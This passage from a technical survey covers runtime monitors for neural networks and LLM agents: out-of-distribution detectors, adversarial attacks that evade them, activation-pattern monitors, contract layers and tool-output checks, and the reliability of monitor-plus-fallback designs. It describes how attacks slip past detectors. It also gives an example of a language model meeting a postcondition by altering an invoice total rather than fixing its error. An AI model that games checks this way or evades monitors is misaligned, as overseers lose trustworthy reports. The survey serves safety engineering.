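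Fang and colleagues also show that, if there are only finitely many ordinary sources to consider, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be close to the best for every outside source that might accompany the same ordinary data. The bright and dim worlds do not meet this condition. They conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data, which fits the better benchmark results on far images. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

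Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such results are much more pessimistic than practical experience suggests. They let the number of training images needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one number that is enough for all cases, and detection becomes possible in several cases where it had been impossible. This helps explain why detectors often work, but it doesn't tell an engineer how many images are enough, because that depends on the source of the outside inputs, which the engineer hasn't seen.

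### Unfamiliar features and uncertain answers

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors measure the wrong thing, even when the outside images are easy to tell apart by eye. Scores based on the output measure uncertainty about the class, while feature distances measure whether the network's features are unusual. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may classify an airplane as a dog with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

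In one test, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had to flag pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Ordinary inputs can also produce uncertain outputs. ImageNet photographs that contain several kinds of object make a network's classification uncertain, and output scores separated these photographs from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

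To see how much better a feature score could get, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and outside images, although a real detector's developers wouldn't have the outside images. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of images. They call this error irreducible, but the result limits only linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better. The best existing scores did worse than the linear classifier, so the gap in practice is also large.

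To detect outside images, developers can add a class for "none of these", but this worked only when the outside images in training resembled those in the test. They can also train the network to be unsure about outside images. This improved detection on most test sets, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. Another option is to use an autoencoder or another model of the ordinary images, but Li and colleagues found that a better model of the ordinary data sometimes made a worse detector.

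Their argument applies to a greasy lens. Developers want the camera network to estimate distance correctly despite a little grease, so good training should make its features respond to grease as little as possible. The better the training works, the less information those features give a detector about the lens.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of images outside the assumption would miss many of a network's mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* simulates such a detector by using the true labels to flag every outside image and accept every ordinary one. The experiments combine 27 sets of outside images with two network designs. When the outside images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. It missed more when the outside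 images were blurred, brightened or attacked.

These tests contain a much larger share of outside images than a car would encounter on the road. Suppose again that 1 frame in 1,000 is outside, and that the network is wrong on all of those frames and on 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 frames, it makes 100 errors on outside frames and 4,995 on ordinary frames. A perfect detector of outside frames would catch only about 2% of these errors.

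A detector that treats every brightened image as outside the assumption would also reject many correct answers. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly. Doubling the brightness lowered its accuracy to 80.4%, so rejecting all of those images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. At four times the brightness, accuracy was only 37.9%, but there is no obvious threshold between the two levels at which images begin to fall outside the assumption.

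Dario and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose thresholds, evaluates monitors directly by how well they reject wrong answers.

This is the right standard for a monitor that works alone, but a contract divides the work between testing and the detector. Tests before deployment measure how often the network fails on ordinary images, and the detector signals when that failure rate no longer applies. The measured rate already includes wrong estimates on ordinary images, so a detector can be useful without catching any of them, provided that it flags the conditions in which the failure rate rises.

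Engineers can write the detector into the contract by making the assumption "the detector's score is at most τ". The car can then check the assumption exactly for every frame, and the developers can measure the network's error rate on images that pass. But the guarantee must then hold for every image that passes, including images that an attacker has altered.

### Small changes that look ordinary

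Researchers disagree about whether a slightly perturbed image falls outside the assumption. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, counts attacks as out-of-distribution inputs, along with noise and unfamiliar objects. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that an ordinary image with a small perturbation is still ordinary. On that view, a network that misclassifies the image has broken its guarantee, and the detector is correct not to flag it, though a car relying on the network would still get no warning.

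That paper also measured how often detectors flag such images. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 to make a classifier fail, and the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. Nine detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and between 0.06% and 8% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images. Some therefore flagged attacked images less often than unaltered ones. (A few of the networks had robust training, so some of the attacks on them may have failed, and silence would then be harmless.)

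In a larger comparison, *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) evaluated 16 detectors on several datasets and judged all of them inadequate. The table shows the AUROC for telling attacked ImageNet images from unaltered ones, using the same type of network as the benchmark table. The first two attacks change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The third, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

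| Score | Many small steps | One step | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| SCALE | 0.2% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

An AUROC of 0.1% means that the attacked images almost always look more ordinary than the real ones. The many-step attack continues after the label has changed, until the network is extremely confident in the wrong class. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports the same effect on 14 networks. The AUROC of the highest class probability fell from 37% at ε = 2/255 to 11% at 4/255 and 2% at 8/255, so stronger attacks were harder to detect with this score.

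A monitor could also flag images that look suspiciously ordinary, which would catch most of these overconfident mistakes. This would do little against DeepFool, whose images get scores much closer to those of unaltered images.

The Mahalanobis score detects the many-step attack almost perfectly, but is close to chance on the other two. It was also the weakest of the five on ImageNet's ordinary out-of-distribution images. Lorenz and colleagues observe that detectors tend to do well on either attacks or natural changes, but rarely on both.

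*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which large, visible changes made images hard for people to recognise but the network kept its original, correct answer. Detectors that use confidence or energy flagged none of these images, while a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. Detectors that rely on output scores can therefore miss a large change as easily as a small one if the network stays confident.

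A better score may not solve the problem, because engineers want it to distinguish a perturbed image from the original but also to resist manipulation through small changes. Suppose that moving every pixel value by one step can change the detector's score by at most 0.01. The detector can then tell the two images apart only if the original's score is within 0.01 of the threshold. A detector that reacts strongly to tiny changes could separate them, but it would have the same weakness as the network, and an attacker could use this to get an image past it.

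Natural changes can be even harder to detect. When a camera's view shifts sideways by two pixels, the old and new frames both resemble many frames in the training data. If the distance estimate jumps from 40 m to 55 m between them, a score based on each image's similarity to the training data gives no basis for flagging either one. To detect the problem, a monitor has to compare the network's outputs for the two frames.

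## Checking the network's outputs while it runs

When the camera network's estimate jumps from 40 m to 55 m between two nearly identical frames, at least one estimate must be badly wrong, because two estimates within 2 m of the same true distance would differ by at most 4 m. A monitor can therefore detect that the network has violated its contract without knowing the true distance.

Few violations are this easy to establish, so monitors for deep networks usually have to test something measurable that tends to go wrong when the requirement is violated. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues call this a surrogate in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*. Some surrogates use only the network's inputs and outputs, while others need values from inside it.

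### Comparing each input with earlier ones

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, present Clemont, a tool that looks for conflicts between a network's answers. It tests *run-time robustness*, which requires that no two inputs received so far are close together but have distant outputs. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, this means that for every pair i and j,

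if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then d(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ δ.

Global robustness sets the same condition for all possible inputs, so a single violation during a run proves that the network is not globally robust. A run without violations does not show whether the condition holds for inputs that the network has not received.

No useful classifier is globally robust, but a run can meet the weaker requirement if no two of its inputs are close together on opposite sides of a boundary between classes.

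Clemont stores every input with its output as a record. It sets the distance between two records to the distance between their inputs if the outputs differ by more than δ, and to infinity otherwise. It then looks for every stored record within ε of the new one, a well-studied problem called fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search. Suppose δ is 0.5 m and a new image with an estimate of 40.2 m is within ε of two stored images, with estimates of 40 m and 43 m. The search returns only the image with the 43 m estimate, and the monitor raises an alarm and shows that image.

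The monitor needs only the component's inputs and outputs, so it works on a black-box component of any size. Gupta and colleagues tested it on the worst and best networks they found on RobustBench for each dataset, with a mix of ordinary and attacked images. The table gives the share of attacked images that caused a violation and the overhead of the simplest search, which compares each new image with every stored one.

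| Test images | ε | Violations, worst network | Violations, best network | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8% | 19.6% | 3.7 ms | 2.2 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 5.5 ms | 2.1 GB |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.7% | 18.6% | 260 ms | 64 GB |

The paper prints these rates as 0.948, 0.196 and so on under a per cent heading, but they are almost certainly fractions. On RobustBench, an attack lowers the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 94.8 percentage points and the best network's by 20.0. The violation rates should be close to these drops if the monitor compares each attacked image with its original. On CIFAR-100, even the worst network had adversarial training, which probably explains why the two rates are so similar.

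The ImageNet test used 10,000 images, which a car taking ten images a second would collect in about 17 minutes. The average search took 0.26 s, longer than the 0.1 s between images, and searches get slower as the store grows. Gupta and colleagues used only CPUs, so GPUs might speed up the search. The car could also store only the last few seconds of images, but it would then miss conflicts with older ones.

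### When there is no earlier neighbour

These tests favoured the monitor because it also received the original of each attacked image. An attacker on the road would send only the altered version. If that image has no close neighbour in the store, the monitor raises no alarm, however wrong the network's answer is. The monitor can also miss a wrong answer on the first frame that shows a vehicle around a bend, because that frame may have no close neighbour either.

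Close neighbours are rare when the monitor compares pixel values, even without an attacker. Sensor noise alone can put two photographs of a motionless scene more than 8/255 apart, so a monitor with ε = 8/255 would treat them as unrelated. It would probably also miss the jump from 40 m to 55 m if camera movement had shifted the image sideways by two pixels, because that changes some pixel values much more.

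Clemont can instead use a second network to turn each image into 384 numbers that describe its content, and compare those. This reduced the memory for the ImageNet test to under 0.4 GB and the search time to 33 ms. However, for most types of corruption, the monitor found fewer violations as the corruption got stronger, whereas a car in thickening fog would need it to find more. Gupta and colleagues suspect that strong corruption moves an image more than ε away from its original, so the monitor no longer compares the two.

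The method is better suited to data with few features, because close neighbours are more common. One test used about 6,200 court records with 18 features each, none of them altered to cause conflicts. A network from earlier fairness research treated similar people differently in 55.4% of cases, and a version trained for fairness did so in 40.6%.

### Proving robustness for each new image

A different monitor can catch an altered image that has no earlier neighbour, without seeing the original. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph by at most ε, and the monitor proves that every image within ε of the altered one gets the same label as the altered one. The original photograph is one of those images, so the attack has not changed the label. If the attack did change the label, no such proof exists and the monitor raises an alarm.

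Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, suggests checking outputs at runtime with tools such as the network design of Leino and colleagues. Their design uses a bound that is available before the drive begins, so checking an image takes little more than comparing the class scores. A general verifier that can take minutes per image would be too slow for a car.

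This monitor needs the network's parameters, or many queries per image if it uses randomized smoothing. It also rejects many correct answers, including about a quarter of those from Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. An attacker who can't change an answer unnoticed could still trigger alarms. As with randomized smoothing, the proof can also succeed when the network gives a wrong answer in fog.

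### Patterns in the hidden layers

A monitor can also compare the values a new image produces inside the network with those produced by the training images. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training images through the trained network and record which neurons in a hidden layer are on and which are off. During operation, the monitor warns if no recorded pattern is similar enough to the new image's pattern.

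Suppose a layer has six neurons and the training images produced only the patterns 110010 and 110011. The monitor tolerates a difference in one position. A new image with the pattern 110111 passes, because it differs from the second recorded pattern in one position. An image with the pattern 001101 triggers a warning, because it differs from both in at least five. A higher tolerance gives fewer false alarms but lets more unusual images pass. With a suitable tolerance, the monitors flagged a significant share of wrong classifications at a low false-alarm rate.

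A simpler monitor records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron in training. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes how to build both kinds. Each can miss inputs that the other flags. Suppose two neurons had the values 5 and −5 for half of the training images, and −5 and 5 for the rest. If a new image produces 5 and 5, both values are within their ranges, but the two neurons were never on together in training, so only the on-off monitor would flag it. If an image produces 500 and −5, the on-off pattern occurred in training, but 500 is outside the first neuron's range, so only the range monitor would flag it.

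*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that it is unclear which layer to monitor. Another difficulty is that if the monitor records patterns from images the network gets wrong in training, it will also accept patterns that accompany mistakes. The overview describes a method that chooses neurons whose values are always positive or always negative for a given class. The method sets limits on these values in a way that reduces the influence of wrong predictions, and raises an alarm when too many neurons are outside their limits.

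These monitors need the network's hidden values, which a supplier may not want to disclose. The supplier could build the monitor into the component and expose only its alarm. An attack may still evade the monitor, since changes that make the network output the wrong class can also produce hidden values typical of that class.

### Rules learned from TaxiNet's mistakes

Developers can also look for neuron values that tend to accompany mistakes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) tries this on TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. The study counts an estimate as invalid if it is off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. A program learned rules that predict invalid estimates from the neuron values in three of the network's last layers. If an image produces values that match a rule, it fails the check and the system takes another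 picture. After a set number of failures in a row, the system hands control to a fallback such as the pilot.

Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. The table shows how often TaxiNet put the aircraft in the correct position section, out of five, and the correct heading section, out of three. The last two rows follow from the other figures.

| | Position | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all images | 62.4% | 70.0% |
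| Correct, images that passed | 65.8% | 76.0% |
| Wrong estimates rejected | 25% | 34% |
| Correct estimates rejected | 13% | 11% |

The check therefore misses about 75% of position errors and 66% of heading errors. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the rules are meant to detect errors above 1 m or 5 degrees, and an estimate can be that far off and still be in the correct section. But the network is still unreliable, because it gets the position wrong in a third of the images that pass.

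The study put these error rates into a model of the aircraft and its controller. The check lowered the estimated chances of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far. The estimated chance of handing over control was very small, but the model assumes that each new picture has an independent 82.1% chance of passing, which makes the probability of three failures in a row only 0.6%. On a real taxiway, glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next two as well, so handovers could be much more common than estimated.

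The study names local robustness and confidence as other possible checks. The researchers couldn't use existing versions of them, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and they didn't have its training data. A confidence check takes little computation, but it is useful only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Adversarial examples can make confidence a poor guide to accuracy, because networks are often highly confident in their wrong answers to them.

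### Contracts around a language model

Outputs from a language model can be easier to check than distance estimates, because a program can require them to have a certain form. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, wraps each call to a language model in a contract, using "DbC" for design by contract. The programmer defines types for the input and output, such as a record with a date and an amount, and adds preconditions and postconditions. The layer then works in steps:

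1. It checks the input's type and the preconditions.
2. It asks the model for an output of the required type.
3. It checks the postconditions.
4. If a check fails, it can send the error message back to the model and ask for a correction, up to a set number of times.
5. Whether or not the checks succeed, it runs the programmer's own function, which can return a safe default after a failure.

The layer needs no access to the model's internals. It records how often recent calls met the contract, since the model may meet it on one call and break it on the next. Leoveanu-Condrei describes the design but doesn't test how often the accepted outputs are correct.

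Suppose a model reads an invoice, and a postcondition requires the items to add up to the total. The invoice lists items of £40 and £25 and a total of £65, but the model reads the first item as £46. The check fails with an error message that the sum is wrong. The model could then pass the check either by correcting the item to £40 or by changing the total to £71.

Corrections to the input carry a similar risk. In Meyer's scheme, the caller has to fix a broken precondition, but this layer can prompt the model to do it, for example by filling in a missing email address. The result will have the form of an email address, but it may not be the customer's address.

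Leoveanu-Condrei proposes that two agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. Agents that read totals of £65 and £71 from the same invoice would therefore count as equivalent if both satisfied the contracts.

### Checking what tools return to an agent

An agent also relies on results from its tools, such as a shop's order database. A timeout is obvious, but a negative price or an old error page can arrive in the expected format, and the agent may treat it as fact. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) applies contracts to these results. The language model then relies on another component's guarantee, as the brake controller does.

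A program learns the contracts from records of successful runs. It might learn that the order number in a reply matches the one in the request, that a price is always positive, or that one date never comes before another. It accepts a rule only if every example obeys it. It produced 15,041 rules from 400 recorded tasks in under two seconds, without calling a language model. Some rules could be coincidences. The program needs only three examples to accept the rule that an amount is always positive, so if all three were purchases, the first refund could cause a false alarm.

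When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the note. Four language models each attempted 80 tasks with faults inserted by the researchers. The notes raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1%.

In a separate check on similar tasks, the monitor flagged 79.6% of the faults and 1.39% of the normal results. An earlier version that checked only the format flagged 55% and 18%, respectively. The specific rules therefore greatly improved detection, but they may not explain why the agents did better. The list of other tools apparently helped the agents more than the details of what was wrong. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list, the benefit disappeared. With the list, a general warning seemed to work as well as a detailed one, though the tests were too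 small to rule out a moderate difference.

The learned rules also cover only certain kinds of fault. In another test, someone who had not seen the rules wrote faults based on real incidents, and the monitor flagged about 46% of them. In one group, it caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers, but 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text.

Counting completed tasks would have missed some of this damage. Corrupted values spread further in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successful.

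### Checking an agent's written procedures

Some agents reuse *skills*, which are written procedures for tasks such as setting up a web server. A skill can stop working when a web address or software version changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the conditions that a skill depends on as its contract. The paper's tool, SkillGuard, finds these conditions using fixed text patterns and a language model. It ignores web addresses and version numbers that appear only in comments or examples.

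In one test, SkillGuard received a list of known changes and had to identify which skills they affected. All its alarms were correct with each of five language models. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. However, it found 76% of the relevant changes with the best model and only 24% with the worst.

Finding changes without a list was harder. Of 49 real skills, 22 were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these (55%) and two others. A later review concluded that those two were also outdated, but Fan and colleagues kept the original figures as their main result.

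In one breakdown of the results, SkillGuard with its best model caught every changed web address and version number, but only 60–67% of changes to settings or data formats. It checks a skill's assumptions about its surroundings, which is useful before an agent starts work, but a skill can still contain a wrong instruction even if all its links and software versions are current.

### Outputs that pass but are false or unstable

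Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide refunds, and a customer who paid £50 is owed £20. The checks above would catch only some of the agent's mistakes.

| Check | Output it rejects | Wrong output it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The refund must be an amount of money | "soon" | £500 |
| The refund must not exceed the price paid | £500 | £30 |
| The order number must match the request | A refund for another order | £30 for the right order |

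A programmer could add a rule that calculates the correct refund, but if the rule covered every case, the shop wouldn't need a language model to decide the amount. When nobody can fully specify a task, some incorrect outputs will satisfy every stated condition.

These checks also examine one output at a time, so they can't detect sensitivity to wording. Suppose the agent offers £20 when a customer writes "my parcel never came" and £30 for "my parcel didn't arrive". Both amounts satisfy the rules in the table. Only a comparison between the two runs reveals the problem, as with the camera network's estimates of 40 m and 43 m.

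Gupta and colleagues plan to extend Clemont to spam filters, where it would warn when messages with similar meanings get different verdicts. This requires a way to measure how close two meanings are, and an unusual message may have no similar earlier message to compare it with. A monitor could instead reword each message and compare the filter's verdicts on the different versions, which needs only extra queries.

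Such a monitor could raise many alarms. If it required full agreement, it would have flagged almost 40% of the questions in Rosenfeld and colleagues' rewording test. It would also have accepted any wrong answer that the model gave every time.

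## How dependable the monitor must be and what follows an alarm

An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. A monitor can close this gap. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, write the contract of a monitored component as

(A ⇒ G) and (¬A ⇒ Alarm).

The first part is the ordinary contract, and the second requires an alarm whenever the assumption fails. On a wet road, the camera network's estimate can then be badly wrong without breaking the contract, as long as the car gets a warning.

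A warning alone doesn't stop the car, so safety now depends on the monitor and the fallback as well as the network, and each needs its own contract.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight, dry road, vehicle 5 to 80 m ahead | Estimate within 2 m of the true distance |
| Monitor | Its own sensors work | Alarm within 0.2 s if the network's assumption fails |
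| Fallback | Brakes work, and the alarm leaves enough road to stop | Car stops without hitting anything |

The fallback takes over when the network's assumption has failed, so it can't rely on that assumption. On a wet road, the car might slow by only 3 m/s every second, instead of 6 on a dry one. From 15 m/s, it would then need 37.5 m to stop instead of 18.75 m, so a fallback designed with the dry-road figure would fail in the rain.

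The monitored contract does not require an alarm for a bad estimate made in good conditions, so engineers still need tests or an output monitor to catch those errors.

### What a monitor can miss in a simple program

Sokolsky and colleagues test the idea on a short program that adds up the distance travelled between GPS points. Each line of input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor checks that times never decrease and that coordinates are within range, but it receives only the values that an input library passes to the program.

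If a new sensor adds the altitude to each line, one version of the program reads the altitude as the next timestamp. The monitor will probably detect this, because the values soon stop making sense. If the line breaks disappear, another version reads the first point and ignores the rest of the journey. The distance it calculates is wrong, but the one point it read is valid, so the monitor raises no alarm.

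The contract requires the monitor to catch every input that violates the assumption, but the researchers' method can prove only that the monitor never raises an alarm when the input satisfies it. For a file format, engineers can work out which violations the monitor can't detect, but they can't do this for photographs because nobody can fully specify the assumption.

### How rarely the monitor and fallback may fail

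Suppose the network makes one dangerous error an hour, meaning an error that will cause an accident unless something intervenes. The car maker wants at most one accident per 100,000 hours. The monitor and fallback together may then fail in at most 1 error in 100,000. If m is the share of dangerous errors that the monitor misses, and r is the share of the remaining errors in which the fallback fails, the requirement is

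m + (1 − m) × r ≤ 1/100,000.

A monitor that misses 5% of dangerous errors would allow an accident every 20 hours, even with a perfect fallback.

By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to observe about 300,000 dangerous errors without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the requirement. If they split the allowance equally and tested the two parts separately, they would need about 600,000 tests of each.

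At one error an hour, 300,000 errors take 300,000 hours of driving, or about 34 years for a single car. A better network doesn't shorten the test. If it makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the monitor and fallback can be allowed to fail on 1 in 100, so 300 errors are enough, but collecting them still takes 300,000 hours. Testing the whole car and counting accidents would take as long. Testing the monitor separately saves time only if engineers can produce errors faster than they occur on the road, for example in simulation, or can prove part of the claim.

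Aviation has much stricter targets. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit for the most serious failures of commercial aircraft as one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) cites an estimate of hundreds of billions of hours for autonomous control systems. Both papers recommend adding a monitor and a fallback, which they call *run-time assurance*. This helps only if engineers can establish the reliability of both parts without counting failures.

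### Errors that the network and monitor share

Suppose the network is dangerously wrong on 1 frame in 1,000, and the monitor cannot detect a dangerous error on 1 frame in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct rate of undetected errors, 1 frame in a million, only if the failures are independent.

Suppose instead that all the failures occur in low sun, which affects 1% of frames. In low sun, the network fails on 10% of frames and so does the monitor, so each has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the low-sun frames, both fail on 1% of those frames, or 1 frame in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times the rate we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. If the monitor fails on all the frames where the network fails, it catches none of the network's failures.

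Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that failures of the two parts can be related even when separate teams build them. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one part fails, the input is more likely to be hard and the other part is more likely to fail too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such related faults as common in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce them.

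Testers have to measure the monitor's miss rate on the network's dangerous errors, because a miss rate measured on a general collection of unfamiliar images could be much lower.

Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication can be valid if one part is simple enough that it may contain no design faults. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail in at most 1 emergency in 1,000. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

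Let p₁ be the probability that the main system fails in a random emergency, and p₂ the probability that the second system contains any design fault. The probability that both fail is then at most

p₁ × p₂.

If the second system has no design fault, it never fails for that reason. If it has one, at worst it fails whenever the main system does. Whether the fault exists doesn't depend on which emergency occurs, so we can multiply p₁, the probability that the main system fails in an emergency, by p₂, the probability that the second system has a design fault. With p₁ = 1/1,000 and p₂ = 1/100, both systems fail in at most 1 emergency in 100,000.

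Engineers have only estimates of p₁ and p₂, and the same misunderstanding could make both too low. The argument also doesn't suit a learned detector, because nobody could plausibly claim that such a detector never makes a mistake. It could suit a short, hand-written check if the check receives good data. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which was caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor readings that had no independent backup.

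### Whether a monitor can be less fragile than the network

If the monitor is also a neural network, an attacker may be able to fool both. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that noticing that someone has altered an image is nearly as hard as classifying the image correctly.

The proof concerns a *detector*, which here means a classifier that can also reject an image. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies each altered version within ε. Rejecting the original counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

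Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of that image for one that the detector accepts, and output its label.

Suppose an attacker has changed the original by at most ε/2. The search in the second step always finds an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the changed image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. The new classifier is therefore right on every image on which the detector was robust.

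The argument requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual pixel distances meet this condition, but the usual measure for an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, does not. The theorem also doesn't cover fog or unfamiliar objects.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper claimed at least 75% robust accuracy for its detector on CIFAR-10 for changes of Euclidean length 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another claimed at least 81% at ε = 20/255, which implies 81% at 10/255. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in mid-2026 reached 73.7% even at the smaller limit of 8/255. Attackers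 who took the detector into account have evaded many published detectors.

This does not prove that robust detection is impossible. Robust classifiers may well exist, since people seem able to ignore small changes to an image. The search in the second step could also take far too long to run, so a fast robust detector might exist even if no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts that more computing time would help much, because a lack of training data seems to limit today's classifiers more, but calls the question open.

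The option to reject an image also has a benefit. In the comparison, one classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at ε = 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255. A car that can brake when the detector rejects an image might therefore withstand changes about twice as large.

A monitor can gain more from information the attacker can't alter. For example, changing the pixels in a camera image doesn't affect a radar reading.

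### Monitors with a proof of robustness

Small input changes can also cause false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* describes a laboratory race track where monitors based on neuron values from training images gave too many false alarms. Slight changes in daylight were one likely cause.

To build the proposed monitor, a program calculates, for each training image, the range of values that each neuron could take if the image changed by at most Δ. If a neuron has the value 4.8 for one image but could take any value from 4.5 to 5.2 after such a change, the monitor records the whole range instead of only 4.8. This provably prevents any image within Δ of a training image from triggering an alarm.

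On the track, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected about the same share of unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness, a construction site and ice. At ten images a second, the lower rate would still produce a false alarm every 80 seconds on average.

The proof covers only false alarms. If an attacker changes a training image by less than Δ and the network then gives a wrong answer, the monitor is guaranteed to raise no alarm. Detecting this attack would require proving local robustness for each new image, as described earlier.

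### A statistical guarantee for a monitored network

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that a neural network alone can be reliable enough for the most critical uses. They propose treating the network and its monitor as one component and giving a statistical guarantee for the pair.

To build the monitor, developers record the network's internal features for many images, along with whether each answer was correct. They group similar images and draw a box around each group in feature space. Positive boxes come from images the network answered correctly, and negative boxes from images it got wrong. The monitor accepts a new answer if the image's features fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one.

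The guarantee has two levels:

- For each box, the probability that the monitor misjudges an answer in that box is at most some limit, with a stated confidence.
- Across all inputs, the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether an input falls within the confirmed boxes is at most another limit, also with a stated confidence.

If 1,000 new test images fall in one positive box and the network is right on all of them, the 3/n rule puts the error rate in that box below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The images should be new because developers drew the box around answers they already knew were correct.

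Each of these limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 100 positive boxes, about five could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the developers would need 99.95% confidence in each. With 1,000 images per box, that raises the limit to about 0.76%. Testing all 100 boxes would take 100,000 images, and the limit would still be far above the target of 1 in 100,000.

Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work. The guarantee would also apply only to the distribution that produced the test images.

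### Switching to a simpler controller

Many fallbacks follow the *Simplex* pattern, which Crenshaw (2008) attributes to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. A complex, not fully verified controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller when danger approaches. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the pattern to test new controllers and to update software while a system was running.

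Zheng and colleagues point out that the two controllers can do different jobs. A self-driving car's fallback needs to stop the car safely but doesn't need to reach the destination, so it is much easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers can change the complex controller without repeating the fallback's safety proof.

In the usual version, the monitor predicts whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over a moment later. To do this, the monitor needs the system's current state, including the distance that the car relies on the camera network to estimate. Dario and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors can use redundant sources of information, but that vision tasks often have no simple alternative to a neural network.

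### Four monitors for a taxiing aircraft

A taxiing aircraft does have other ways to estimate its position. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a system in which a neural network uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway or taxiway. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the line without using the network:

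- A GPS monitor tracks the aircraft's movement from its measured velocity.
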